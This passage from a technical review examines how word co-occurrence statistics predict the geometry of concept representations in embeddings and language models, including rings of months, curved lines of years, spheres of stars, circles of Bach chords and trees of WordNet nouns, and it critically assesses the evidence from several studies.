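| Years 1700–2020 | Exponential kernel fitted to counts | Word embeddings, Gemma 2 2B | Plots |
| Years 1900–2020 | Theorem about linear probes | Word embeddings | Measured error |
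| 48 states | Formula based on distance | Word embeddings, EmbeddingGemma, Gemma 2 2B | Maps |

Each prediction ranks the waves from strongest to weakest. For months, dates and years, it also gives each wave's frequency and relative strength. It does not give the absolute scale, because the team used the kernel of M* rather than that of |M*|, so a fair comparison has to ignore size.

### Months and dates

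In the word embeddings and in Gemma 2 2B, the months lie on a ring in calendar order, and a third component bends the ring into the predicted saddle. The Gram matrices also have the predicted pattern of shifting rows.

"May" does not fit the predicted geometry in the word embeddings, because a single vector represents both the month and the verb. Storan and colleagues found the word 19,115 times in text8, a small sample of Wikipedia, which is about six times as often as a typical month name. They estimate that only 16% of these uses refer to the month.

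The extra uses distort M* because they raise the number of co-occurrences expected by chance. Suppose the month of May occurs near April ten times as often as chance predicts, which gives an M* entry of 1.64. If the verb occurs near April only at the chance rate, the two uses together occur there 0.16 × 10 + 0.84 × 1, or about 2.5, times as often as chance predicts. The entry falls to about 0.85, and the entries for May with the other months shrink in the same way.

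Karkada and colleagues left May out when they calculated the principal components of the word embeddings, so that its odd position could not tilt the plane of the ring. They did not need to exclude it for Gemma 2 2B. When they gave the model month names alone, May stayed out of place through all the layers. Its position improved from layer to layer, as mentioned earlier, only when they used the sentence about the month of the year. The theory does not explain this improvement, which depends on the rest of the prompt.

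Twelve points are too few to show any but the slowest waves clearly. To sample the year more finely, the team treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word and recalculated the table. They then plotted pairs of principal components against each other. If both coordinates are waves, the points must lie on a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates horizontally and vertically, each at a fixed frequency. A cosine and a sine with one cycle a year give a circle. A sine with one cycle against a sine with two gives a figure of eight, and a cosine with one cycle against a cosine with two gives an arch, which the dates trace forward and then back.

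The 365 dates follow the predicted curves. This is more informative than the ring of months, because a smooth figure of eight through hundreds of points requires the faster waves to be present at the right frequencies. The team showed this only for word embeddings and did not repeat it in Gemma 2 2B.

### Years

Years that are far apart occur together less often than they would by chance, so their entries in M* are negative. An exponential kernel is always positive, so the team added a constant to the measured values before fitting the kernel. They expect this to be harmless, because subtracting the average vector removes any constant from the result.

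The fitted kernel predicts that years lie along a bent line with ripples, and they do in both the word embeddings and Gemma 2 2B. Using 1700 and 2020 as end points makes little difference to the shape. In the word embeddings, the individual components also follow the predicted waves, whose fractional numbers of cycles distinguish an open line from a ring. Gemma's Gram matrix has extra bright stripes for years with the same final digits because of how the model splits numbers into tokens.

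The curves for the word embeddings have kinks at the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute the kinks to the many Wikipedia articles about the wars. The symmetry fails if war years occur together more often or less often than other years the same distance apart, as one would expect when an article covers a war from its first year to its last. Frequent mentions of 1943 alone would not cause a kink, because M* corrects for how common each year is.

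A kernel that depends only on distance cannot produce such a kink. The embeddings with these kinks come from the full table of counts, so the kinks are evidence against exact symmetry, but not against the broader claim that the counts determine the shape.

The one result for which the team measured an error concerns reading the date from the vectors. Suppose a linear probe has access only to the r strongest components. On a cycle, the best it can do is add up waves to approximate a straight line, and its error is what the missing faster waves would have contributed. The team proved that, for a very large number of words, the squared error as a share of the variance of the positions is at most

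ε² ≤ (6/π²) / (r/2 − 1/2)

With ten components this is at most 14%. As the number of components r grows, the bound falls roughly as 1/r for positions on a line and as 1/√r for positions on a map, so halving the squared error on a map takes about four times as many components.

To test this, the team used the word embeddings for 1900 to 2020. For each r, they trained a probe on 60 randomly chosen years, tested it on 60 others, and repeated this 100 times. They report that the error on the training years fell at the predicted rate. At 60 components, the probe had as many weights as training years and could fit them perfectly, but its error on the test years peaked. Penalising large weights removed the peak.

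The proof applies to a cycle, but the years form an open line, which makes them easier to read. With s = 1, the formulas for an open line imply that the strongest component alone accounts for 95% of the variance in dates, whereas the first ring of a cycle accounts for 61%. A small error in reading years is therefore unsurprising for any line that runs steadily from early to late, so the component plots are a stricter test of the theory.

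### States

The prediction for the states uses a map and no counts at all. Karkada and colleagues took the latitude and longitude of the centre of each state, calculated the distance d between each pair in units close to one degree of latitude, and assumed

M* = 10 · exp(−d/20)

They chose both numbers by eye. The 10 cannot be realistic, because no entry of M* can exceed 2, but it only scales all the eigenvalues equally and leaves the eigenmodes unchanged. The 20 means that the association between two states falls to 37% over a distance of about 20 degrees. The comparison tests whether something like distance controls the strongest patterns, but not whether the corpus supplies the right kernel.

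The predicted eigenmodes are patterns that change slowly across the country. The team coloured each state on a map by its value in each pattern, and the maps for the word embeddings, EmbeddingGemma and Gemma 2 2B look similar to the predicted ones. For Gemma, the team had to leave out the strongest component, which mainly separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest. They also set the colour range separately for each map, so the maps show the shape of each pattern but not its strength.

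The Gram matrices for the states are messier than the maps. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that the learned matrices contain information about the states besides their location, which a formula based on distance cannot capture. Word embeddings with few dimensions represented the geography more faithfully.

The theory also implies that the representation of a map should be curved. When the team calculated the embedding of a square grid with an exponential kernel, the middle of the grid kept its layout while the edges were distorted, and cross-sections of the embedded sheet had the same horseshoe shape as the line of years. A linear probe could therefore recover the rough layout of a country even though the sheet is strongly curved.

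### Scores for the months

In October 2026, Storan and colleagues repeated the analysis for months and quantified the fit. Their corpus, text8, contains 17 million words. The Wikipedia text in the original study is about 160 times as long. Every month except May appears between 2,771 and 3,650 times in text8. They used the same window of 16 and distance weights as the original study.

May needed special treatment again. In text8, where digits are spelled out as words, the team kept an occurrence of "may" only if the word before it was a digit, the next two words were both digits, or a neighbouring word was another month. This left 3,129 occurrences, similar to the counts for the other months. Filtering is better than leaving May out of the axes, because the theory must then predict positions for all twelve months.

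The twelve-by-twelve table of associations between months has 78 separate values. Averaging over all pairs the same number of months apart reduces these to seven, one for each interval from zero to six months. The seven averages explain 87% of the variance in the table (R² = 0.87), so the interval between two months accounts for most of the variation in how strongly they are associated.

The strongest eigenmodes of the unaveraged table come in approximate pairs, as the theory predicts:

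| Eigenmode | Eigenvalue | Closest frequency (cycles per year) | Share of the mode at that frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.17 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.59 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 2 | 0.88 |

A random pattern would have a share of about 0.17 at any of these frequencies, so the modes are close to pure waves. The slower modes are stronger. Exact symmetry would also make the two eigenvalues in a pair equal, but here the first is over a third larger than the second, which makes the ring an ellipse about 17% longer than it is wide.

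The relative strength of the two rings is weaker evidence for the exponential kernel. On average, the one-cycle pair is 2.3 times as strong as the two-cycle pair, compared with 3.5 times in the earlier example with s = 1. An exponential kernel can produce a ratio of 2.3 if the association falls to 37% in a little under two months, or if the diagonal entries are higher than the kernel implies. Storan and colleagues used the measured averages and assumed no formula for the kernel, so they did not need to choose between these explanations.

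They used the seven averages to calculate where each month should lie in the four strongest components, then rotated or reflected each predicted plane to fit the actual one. The average cosine between a month's predicted and actual positions was 0.96 (an angle of 16 degrees). Without the filter for "may", it was 0.90. When they shuffled the month labels 500 times, the average was 0.35, and 95% of the shuffles scored below 0.53. Shuffled labels score above zero because some rotation always brings twelve wrongly labelled points into partial agreement.

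These are the clearest numbers available for the months, but the team calculated the "actual" positions from the same twelve-by-twelve table that supplied the seven averages, not from a separately trained model. The cosine of 0.96 and the R² of 0.87 therefore both measure how symmetric the counts are. The table also leaves out the influence of all other words, which is strong enough to restore the ring even after the counts for month pairs are deleted. The replication shows that the symmetry is visible in a small corpus, with about 3,000 mentions of each month, but it adds no evidence to the comparison with Gemma 2 2B, which still relies on plots.

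### Why a static theory might hold in a transformer

The formulas describe models that give each word one fixed vector, but Gemma 2 2B revises its vectors in every layer, so it is not obvious why the formulas should apply to its representations. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) offers a partial explanation by studying the average effect of attention.

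Each attention module contains several units called heads. For every token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds to the token's representation a weighted average of vectors calculated from them. The weights depend on the text. Adler and colleagues averaged them over a corpus of web pages to get P(s, t), the average weight that token s gives to token t. They then approximated the head's average contribution to s as

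z(s) = Σ P(s, t) · v(c(t)), summed over all tokens t

Here c(t) is the average representation of token t in that layer, and v is the head's fixed transformation. The approximation leaves out any tendency of a head to give a token more weight when the token's content in that text is unusual.

Starting from the embeddings, they applied this formula for every head in a layer, passed the result through the layer's MLP, and repeated the process to the end of the network. The calculation never runs the model on a text. They compared its output with the true average representation of each token, measured on separate documents for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. To find out how much depends on attention, they also replaced P with simpler tables, including one of how often tokens occur within five words of each other. The scores are average cosines over the layers, after subtracting the mean representation:

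| Source of the attention weights | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's average attention | 0.907 | 0.830 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.834 | 0.724 |
| None, with each token processed alone | 0.797 | 0.686 |
| Average attention, shuffled between tokens | 0.672 | 0.616 |

Relative to processing tokens alone, co-occurrence counts achieve about a third of the improvement that average attention brings in GPT-2, and about a quarter in Gemma 2 2B. These figures suggest a smaller effect than Adler and colleagues describe when they conclude that co-occurrence reproduces much, but not all, of the effect of average attention. In Qwen-3-14B, a larger model, average attention scored 0.816 and the counts scored 0.258, but the comparison is not fair because a numerical instability in the first layer affected the counts' score.

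The high score for tokens processed alone is one reason static geometry might survive into later layers. The residual stream begins with the embedding, so much of a token's average representation in later layers follows from its embedding and the network's fixed weights. If the embeddings of the months already form a ring, later layers do not have to build one from scratch.

Attention could also preserve a ring while adding to it. Suppose the average attention between months depends only on the interval between them, as their co-occurrence does. The cosine identity used earlier then applies to the weighted average in each head, so the head turns a ring of months into another ring with a different radius. Tokens can only attend backwards, so a month might give more weight to the month before it than to the one after. This would rotate the ring without distorting it. The argument covers only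 the averaging step and could fail in the MLPs, which are not linear. The scores above do not test it directly, because they are averages over the 1,000 most frequent tokens, not just months.

Early training gives another reason to expect counts to have an influence. Adler and colleagues examined three Pythia models at 19 stages of training, using intermediate versions that the developers had published. For the same number of frequent tokens, they replaced the output of every attention head with an average that depends on which tokens are in the text but not on their order. Up to about step 100 of 143,000, this made almost no difference to the models' predictions, although the models were learning fast. The typical probability they gave to the correct next token rose more than twentyfold in this period. From about step 128, the replacement began to make the predictions worse.

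At the start of training, then, these models learn from roughly the information that co-occurrence counts contain, so the counts could shape the embeddings before the models learn to use word order. But this period covers less than a thousandth of training, and the experiment measured predictions, not geometry. It does not show whether a ring formed at this stage would last.

All of this concerns a token's average representation, which becomes a poorer guide to individual occurrences in later layers. In GPT-2, token identity explains about 90% of the variance in the representation at the input, averaged over dimensions, and about 25% by layer 11. Karkada and colleagues avoided most of this variation by using the same sentence for every month. In ordinary text, a month's representations should be much more scattered around its place on the ring. The average for "May" would mix the month with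 the verb, as its word embedding does. The correction they observed in Gemma 2 2B must therefore come from processing specific to the prompt, which neither word counts nor average attention can describe.

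## Which groups of words should form a ring, a sphere or a tree

Researchers already knew that months form a ring in language models when Karkada and colleagues calculated the ring from counts. A more ambitious theory would predict the shape of any group of words from its counts. To make such predictions, Storan and colleagues measure whether a group's co-occurrence table has a particular symmetry, and they prove which shape follows if it does.

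### Measuring a symmetry

A symmetry of M* is a set of rearrangements of the words that leave the table unchanged. For the months, these move every month forward by the same number of places. Real counts never have this symmetry exactly, so Storan and colleagues average all the entries that the symmetry would make equal and calculate R², the share of the table's variance that remains after averaging.

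Suppose that, for the four seasons, M* is 0.9 for spring–summer and autumn–winter, 0.7 for summer–autumn and winter–spring, 0.2 for spring–autumn and 0.4 for summer–winter. Moving every season forward by one place turns spring–summer into summer–autumn, so under exact symmetry all four neighbouring pairs would have the same entry, and so would the two opposite pairs. The average is 0.8 for neighbouring pairs and 0.3 for opposite pairs. Replacing each entry with its group's average preserves 85% of the variance, excluding the diagonal (R² = 0.85).

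The best candidate is the symmetry that leaves the fewest distinct values in the table without losing much of the variance. For the months, seven values preserved 87% of the variance. A high R² alone is not enough, because a weaker symmetry makes fewer entries equal and always scores at least as well, and one that moves nothing scores 1. At the other extreme, if every rearrangement left the table unchanged, all pairs would have the same entry and the words would be equally far apart, like the corners of a tetrahedron.

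### From a symmetry to a shape

The rearrangements must form a group, which means that doing one after another gives a rearrangement that is also in the set, and each can be undone by one in the set. The first theorem of Storan and colleagues covers the case where exactly one rearrangement takes any given word to any other, as with the months. Each entry of M* then depends only on which rearrangement connects the two words.

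The theorem implies that the eigenmodes of such a table come in blocks. Each rearrangement mixes modes only with others in the same block, and all the modes in a block have the same eigenvalue. For the months, the blocks are the cosine and sine pairs, since moving forward by a month rotates each pair without mixing it with the others. Mathematicians call the patterns behind these blocks irreducible representations, where "representation" does not mean a vector inside a model.

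The symmetry determines which blocks are possible and what each one looks like. The corpus determines how strong each block is, and so which comes first and which a small embedding drops. If the same kind of block can occur more than once, the corpus also determines how the copies combine.

A second theorem covers points on a sphere, such as stars in the night sky. Here many rotations take one star to another, because a rotation about a star's own axis leaves it in place. The symmetry now requires M* to depend only on the angle between two stars. The blocks are spherical harmonics, which are the equivalent of waves on a sphere. Degree 1 has three of them, the x, y and z coordinates, and plotting these against each other gives a sphere. Degree 2 has five, including xy and x² − y², and degree ℓ has 2ℓ + 1. The strength of each degree is

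c_ℓ = ½ ∫ C(t) · P_ℓ(t) dt, from t = −1 to t = 1

Here t is the cosine of the angle, C is the kernel and P_ℓ is the Legendre polynomial of degree ℓ, with P₁ = t and P₂ = (3t² − 1)/2. If M* equals t for stars less than 90 degrees apart and zero otherwise, then c₁ is 1/6 and c₂ is 1/16. The three strongest components form a sphere. The next five each have three-eighths as much variance as each of the first three, and they bend the sphere into further dimensions, much as the two-cycle wave bends the ring of months.

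Both theorems rely on the earlier assumptions about embedding dimensions and negative eigenvalues. Neither guarantees that the simplest block comes first, which requires a suitable kernel, as it did for the months.

### Chords in Bach's chorales

Storan and colleagues looked for a case that the theory of months could not handle and chose the 24 major and minor triads, which are three-note chords. Each of the twelve notes of the scale has one major and one minor triad. Transposition moves every note of a chord up by the same number of semitones, the smallest step on a piano. Inversion turns the scale upside down, which swaps major and minor chords. Together they give 24 transformations, and for any two triads, exactly one of these takes the first to the second. Order matters, because transposing up and then inverting usually gives a different chord from inverting and then transposing up. The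 waves that describe the months work only if order makes no difference.

If chord statistics have this symmetry, the strongest components should place the major triads on one ring and the minor triads on another, with the same radius and in the same plane. Each semitone moves a chord h × 30 degrees around its ring, where h is a whole number from 1 to 5. The strongest h and the rotation of the minor ring relative to the major one depend on the corpus. The theorem also allows simpler one-dimensional patterns, but these turned out to be weak.

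The corpus was Bach's 371 chorales, which contain 24,374 chords of 92 types. Triads make up 78% of them. The team counted which chords occur within three places of each other and compared several possible symmetries:

| Assumed symmetry | Separate values left in the table | R² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1 |
| Transposition only | 26 | 0.830 |
| Transposition and inversion | 19 | 0.822 |
| "PLR", another group of chord transformations from music theory | 19 | 0.442 |
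| Unrelated rings for major and minor | 15 | 0.440 |
| One evenly spaced ring of 24 chords | 13 | 0.699 |
| One ring, with each minor chord on its related major | 7 | 0.632 |

Adding inversion to transposition removes seven values from the table and lowers R² by less than 0.01. The PLR symmetry leaves as many values but gives about half the R², so the result depends on which entries the symmetry makes equal and not only on how many. The team also relabelled the chords at random 2,000 times, and no relabelling came close to 0.822.

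In the strongest plane, h is 5, so each semitone turns a chord by 150 degrees. A musical fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns, so chords a fifth apart are neighbours on the ring. This is the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music teaching. Lahnala and colleagues had already found it in 2021, in chord embeddings trained on about 89,000 popular songs. Symmetry alone would equally allow h = 1, which would make chords a semitone apart neighbours, so the order by fifths comes from the chord counts in Bach's music.

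The predicted and actual positions of the chords in this plane had an average cosine of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled chords. In the next two planes, the cosines were 0.94 and 0.80. Both sets of positions come from the same counts, so high scores are partly expected. In a better test, the team calculated positions from some of the chorales and compared them with embeddings built from others. With only 12 chorales, the averaged table reached a cosine of 0.892. The table without averaging needed about 50 chorales to do as well, though it was slightly better with half the collection. The symmetry is therefore only approximate, but averaging helps when data are scarce.

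### The night sky

The sphere was first observed in language models. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) inserted the names of 188 objects (85 bright stars, all 88 constellations and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters) into 25 prompts such as "in star atlases X lies close to". For each layer of seven models with 32 to 235 billion parameters, they fitted a linear probe to predict the object's position on a unit sphere from the leading principal components at the last token. They tested the probe on each object after fitting it to all the others.

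In six of the models, the probe explained up to 65–85% of the variance in position, and the median error was as low as 12 to 21 degrees. For comparison, a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees. Most of the information was in the top eight components. In many models, only one component was stronger, and it separated stars from constellations.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich also ruled out two other explanations: a flat map in the coordinates astronomers use in their tables, and a three-dimensional map of space. The tables use right ascension, the celestial equivalent of longitude, which jumps from 360 degrees to zero at one line across the sky. A flat map would place neighbouring stars on either side of that line far apart, but the leading components show no sign of this. They don't look like a three-dimensional map either, since a star's distance from the centre of the sphere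 has no consistent relation to its distance from Earth.

The result depends heavily on the prompts. Berdnikov and Liokumovich began with a more varied set and kept only the ones about nearby objects in the night sky, because those prompts gave better scores. With generic prompts such as "the luminosity of X is", the top eight components contained almost no information about position. Unlike the other models, gpt-oss-120b had only a weak sphere, but it could give coordinates to within one degree for more than 70% of the objects it was asked about. A model can evidently store the positions of stars outside the sphere too. They left open what models use the sphere for and whether co-occurrence explains it.

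Storan and colleagues examined the second question using the published data. For Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, they averaged each object's representation over the prompts and calculated the Gram matrix at layer 72, where the positions were easiest to read. The angle between two objects explained 49% of the variance in the matrix, compared with 0.2% for shuffled objects.

Besides a sphere, the theorem predicts that components of degree 2 and higher come after those of degree 1. They do in Mistral Large 2, where the first four components are mostly of degree 1, the next four are mostly of degree 2, and degree 3 comes after that. There are four components of degree 1 instead of three because the difference between stars and constellations takes up part of the space. Five of the seven models have roughly this order, Mixtral-8x22B is borderline, and gpt-oss-120b has no clear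 order.

To score the sphere, the team searched the first four components for the best-fitting three-dimensional subspace and rotated it to match the objects' true positions in the sky. The average cosine was 0.92, against 0.12 for shuffled objects. A similar search for the degree-2 pattern in components 5 to 12 gave 0.73, against 0.17.

These results confirm that the model's geometry has the symmetry of a sphere, but they do not connect it to corpus counts. The analysis used the model's own Gram matrix in place of M* and compared it with positions from an astronomical catalogue. Any process that made similarity fall smoothly with angle would produce the same sequence of harmonics, whether the model learned from co-occurrence, tables of coordinates or descriptions of the sky.

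Places on Earth may also form a sphere. In *there is a globe in your llm*, jacob_drori used linear probes to recover the positions of landmarks on a three-dimensional globe. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but doesn't show that it dominates the representation, which the theorem would predict.

### Four books out of twenty-four

Storan and colleagues used 24 astronomy books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright works, to connect the sphere to counts. Many such books are organized around myths, advice on using a telescope or a few famous constellations. Others guide the reader across the sky from one object to the next, so nearby objects should occur together in the text. The team calculated M* for each book by counting objects that appeared within 30 words of each other, then correlated its entries with the cosines of the true angles between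 objects. They kept the four books whose correlation was higher than at least 95% of the values obtained after shuffling the positions.

| Text | Mentions of sky objects | Correlation with sky position | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Round the Year with the Stars* (1912) | 361 | 0.45 | Yes |
| *A Field Book of the Stars* (1907) | 345 | 0.34 | Yes |
| *Astronomy for Young Australians* (1866) | 116 | 0.26 | Yes |
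| *Astronomy with an Opera-Glass* (1888) | 364 | 0.22 | Yes |
| *Astronomy for Young Folks* (1922) | 301 | −0.08 | No |
| text8 (general Wikipedia text) | 792 | 0.01 | No |

The four books contain 131,000 words and mention 39 objects often enough to analyze. Embeddings calculated from the books placed these objects near their true positions, with an average cosine of 0.55. Shuffling the objects gave an average of 0.22 and a 95th percentile of 0.32. For degree 2, the score was 0.39, just above the shuffles' 95th percentile of 0.35.

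The selection makes these scores hard to interpret. The cosine of the angle is the pattern that gives a sphere, so the team chose books that already had some of the structure it then measured. The team ran the comparison shuffles after choosing the books, so they do not account for the selection. A fairer baseline would shuffle the positions first, choose the best books for the shuffled sky and then score those.

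Selection is unlikely to explain the whole result, though. If none of the 24 books reflected the sky, about one would have passed the test by chance, but four passed. The two with the highest correlations scored above nearly all of their shuffles, although William Tyler Olcott wrote both, so they are not fully independent evidence. It seems safe to conclude that the word counts of some star guides reflect the layout of the sky, but it is less certain how closely.

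It is also unclear how much we can learn from these books about the text that language models train on. Text8 is 130 times as long as the four guides, but its counts show no relation to position. Storan and colleagues attribute this to star names that have other meanings, since "mimosa" and "peacock" rarely refer to stars in an encyclopedia. A model's training text contains both kinds of writing, so counts over all of it could hide the pattern found in the guides. A language model might avoid this problem by using the words "in the night sky" in the prompt to identify the right meaning, but a theory with one fixed vector per word does not describe how.

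Storan and colleagues also answer the objection that 0.55 is far below the model's 0.92. They fitted a kernel to the four books, assumed it was exactly right and generated random counts from it. In 1,000 simulations at the books' actual size, 90% of the scores fell between 0.27 and 0.56. The average score rose to the model's 0.92 with 32 to 64 times as much text, or about 4 to 8 million words of star guides. A large model's training data could plausibly include that much.

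A small sample could explain the gap, but the simulation can't confirm this because it assumes the symmetry that the books are supposed to demonstrate. The real score of 0.55 was also higher than 93% of the simulated scores, which could be luck but is also what one would expect after choosing the books that fit best. Counts from several million words of star guides, chosen without checking how well they match the sky, would show whether the score rises as predicted.

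### Trees of concepts

Many words belong to a hierarchy rather than a cycle or a map. Owls, for example, are a kind of bird, and birds are a kind of animal. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) apply the same approach to such hierarchies. They take the hierarchies from WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones, and measure the distance between two words as the number of links between them.

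In Wikipedia, the average M* for pairs of words falls roughly exponentially with this distance. The kernel therefore has the same form as for months and years, but the different kind of distance leads to a different shape. In a tree where every word above the bottom level has two branches, swapping the two branches below any word leaves all the distances unchanged. From this symmetry and a positive kernel that decreases with distance, Nava and Wyart prove two things:

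- The strongest eigenmode has the same sign for every word and depends only on how general the word is.
- Other eigenmodes contrast the two branches below a particular word, with positive values on one side and negative values on the other. The strongest contrast at a high branching point is at least as strong as the strongest one lower down.

Their example tree has seven words, with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. The kernel they fitted to the counts is

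f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235 d)

This gives 0.57 for words one link apart and 0.17 for words two links apart. For the seven words, the largest eigenvalue is 3.47. The next is 2.71, for the mode that separates plants from animals. The mode that separates flowers from trees and the mode that separates birds from fish both have eigenvalue 1.80. Because their eigenvalues are equal, these two modes can mix in any proportion, like the cosine and sine of a ring. The points don't lie on a smooth curve, since each mode divides the words into groups instead of arranging them in order.

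Nava and Wyart tested this on many trees at once. They kept 11,735 nouns that had a clear main meaning and were single tokens in Gemma 2B, an earlier model than the one used for the months. From these nouns they sampled 15-word trees that split in two at every branching point. Only 21 words could serve as the top of such a tree, and they sampled up to 5,000 trees for each. They compared the predicted modes with word embeddings calculated from the Wikipedia counts and with Gemma's unembeddings, the vectors that a model uses at its output to score each token as the possible next word.

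Their score measures how much the spaces spanned by the k strongest predicted and actual modes overlap. It is 1 for perfect agreement and k/15 on average for a random set. They summarise each tree by adding up the score's excess over k/15 for every k, for a maximum of 7. They present the results as curves, without stating the values. Both sets of vectors score clearly above two baselines, one that shuffles vectors across the whole vocabulary and a stricter one that shuffles them within each tree. With smaller trees of seven words, 144 words could serve as the top, and most of them still scored above the stricter baseline.

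This is a harder test than the ones for chords and stars because a single two-parameter kernel, fitted to the whole vocabulary, had to predict thousands of trees in a model whose training text nobody counted. Nava and Wyart show that M* falls with distance on average, even among pairs whose closest shared ancestor is equally deep in the tree. But they do not report how much of the variance between individual pairs the distance explains, which R² measured for the chords, so the evidence is weaker in that respect.

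In the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the alignment was still above the baselines but much lower than for the unembeddings. Each prompt was just the word itself, such as "Animal", and Nava and Wyart did not search for a better prompt or layer. The months and stars both needed a suitable sentence as a prompt, so these results may underestimate what the models represent.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) offered a rival explanation for the geometry of hierarchies. They argued that a model should store "bird" as "animal" plus a component at right angles to it, so that changing "bird" to "fish" leaves the "animal" part unchanged. They found roughly this pattern in Gemma. Nava and Wyart applied the same measurement to vectors calculated from their kernel alone and found the same approximate right angles, which were not exact even without noise. The pattern is therefore not evidence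 that models arrange concepts this way because it is useful, although it may well be.

### Colours and other candidates

Colours are an obvious candidate for a ring, since hues form a cycle. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley found that OpenAI text embeddings of colour names from an online survey form a loop in the order of the colour wheel. Before plotting, they removed colours with low saturation or high brightness, names that did not clearly refer to a colour and some other outliers.

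Colours vary along three dimensions (hue, saturation and lightness), so the theory of symmetry would not predict a simple ring for the full range of colours. Removing pale and greyish colours makes a ring more likely, because hue then accounts for more of the remaining differences.

Modell and his coauthors predict a concept's shape from how people think about it rather than from corpus counts. They assume that a model's vectors correspond continuously and one-to-one to the concept's values, which implies that a cycle becomes a loop and a line becomes a curve with two ends. If the cosine between nearby vectors also depends only on how far apart their values are, distances along the curve are proportional to distances between the values. The order of the twentieth-century years along the curve had a rank correlation of over 0.99 with their true order.

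The predictions of this theory and the theory of counts can differ when people's idea of a concept doesn't match how they write about it. Colour may be an example, because "red" and "green" are far apart on the colour wheel but often occur together, as in texts about traffic lights. Calculating M* for colour names would show whether the counts support a ring of hues, but none of the studies of colour or symmetry described here has done this.

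A group's shape might also depend on other groups. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared 18 expressions for states of water, from "ice" to "boiling water", with the matching temperatures in degrees Celsius. For each group, they measured how similar the change between one pair of concepts was to the change between another pair. In Gemma 2 2B, the two sets of similarities had a rank correlation of 0.62, against 0.31 for shuffled labels. The two groups therefore share an arrangement, even though the changes in one were almost at right angles to the changes in the other.

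Cowley and colleagues suggest that representations may curve through more dimensions than seem necessary because they need to stay comparable with many other groups. The theory of counts already explains some of this extra curvature by the higher-frequency waves in the kernel. The comparison did not use counts for the water words and the temperatures, and without those counts the two explanations are hard to separate.

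Rings can also come from the prompt. In *Context Is King* (2026), researchers specified a circular order for a set of concepts in the prompt, and the representations of eight models took on that order to varying degrees. Models that formed cleaner rings were better at naming neighbours in the new order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the strength of the imposed geometry and accuracy. A ring that follows an order invented for the prompt cannot come from the corpus counts for those words, so a ring is weak evidence for the theory of counts when the prompt describes how the group is arranged.

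Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 1,000 words in different prompts and measured how each word's representation moved. No single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variance in these movements. They also report that different models arrange concepts in similar ways and that co-occurrence statistics cannot fully explain the similarity. These findings do not contradict the results for months or chords, because the vocabulary is a broad sample rather than a group with a known symmetry. They do suggest that symmetric groups are a favourable case for the theory.

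### Forecasts for a whole vocabulary

No published study appears to have scanned a whole vocabulary to predict which groups of words should form rings, then checked those predictions in a model. Storan and colleagues say that they chose months, chords and celestial objects because their statistics have a symmetry, and that many groups of words will have none. Because their tests start with groups already known to be suitable, they don't show how often symmetric statistics lead to a ring in a language model, or how often a ring appears without them.

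Such a scan would be difficult because a vocabulary of 25,000 words contains about 10⁴⁴ sets of twelve, and each set can be arranged round a ring in about 20 million orders. Some sets would also look symmetric by chance. The scan would need a shorter list of candidates, such as sets of words that share a parent in WordNet, and a baseline from running the same scan on shuffled counts.

Nava and Wyart come closest to a general forecast, since they applied the same kernel to every word that could be the root of a full tree. But they took the trees from WordNet, so they did not have to work out from the counts which words form a hierarchy.

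Engels and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with a model. One feasible test would be to identify the words associated with each of their 1,000 groups of dictionary vectors, calculate how symmetric the counts for those words are, and check whether the three groups that formed circles are among the most symmetric.

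## How many dimensions each concept receives

The proofs for rings, spheres and trees assume that an embedding has enough dimensions for every pattern in the co-occurrence table, but Gemma 2 2B has only 2,304 dimensions for a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The count-based theory ranks the patterns by strength, and this ranking implies how many dimensions the months, the years or a tree of animals should receive. Researchers have tested this implication less than any other part of the theory.

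### Ranking patterns across the vocabulary

A d-dimensional word-embedding model keeps the d strongest eigenmodes of the table for the whole vocabulary, not of the small table for the months. A concept therefore gains dimensions one at a time, as d becomes large enough to include each of its modes.

If the seven words in the tree of organisms were the entire vocabulary, two dimensions would hold only the mode for how general a word is and the mode that separates plants from animals, so "flower" and "tree" would have identical vectors, as would "bird" and "fish". In their tests on nouns, Nava and Wyart kept 2,048 modes to match the number of dimensions in Gemma 2B. Gemma, however, has to represent every other kind of token in the same 2,048 dimensions as the nouns.

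In a large vocabulary, the number of words that share a pattern matters as much as how strongly the pattern affects each pair. Suppose n words have a two-valued attribute that raises M* by β for pairs with the same value and lowers it by β for pairs with different values. The eigenvalue of this pattern is nβ. A weak attribute shared by 1,000 words, with β = 0.1, has an eigenvalue of 100, so it gets a dimension before a strong attribute shared by 50 words, with β = 1, which has an eigenvalue of 50. Word frequency has no direct effect, because M* corrects for it.

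Modes with negative eigenvalues can also take up dimensions, because a model with two vectors per word ranks modes by the absolute value of their eigenvalues. Karkada and colleagues found that most eigenvalues of the Wikipedia table form a dense mass near zero with a fairly sharp edge, and that many others lie beyond that edge. They suggest that the outlying modes are the ones that carry meaning. If so, a model with more dimensions than outlying modes would fill the extra dimensions mostly with noise.

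### Months against gender

Karkada and colleagues calculate the ranking exactly for an invented vocabulary in which the time of year competes with attributes such as gender. Each word has one of N times of year and one of two values for each of m attributes. There is one word for every combination, which makes N × 2ᵐ words. The time of year and the attributes affect co-occurrence independently, so the observed share of a pair divided by its chance share is a product:

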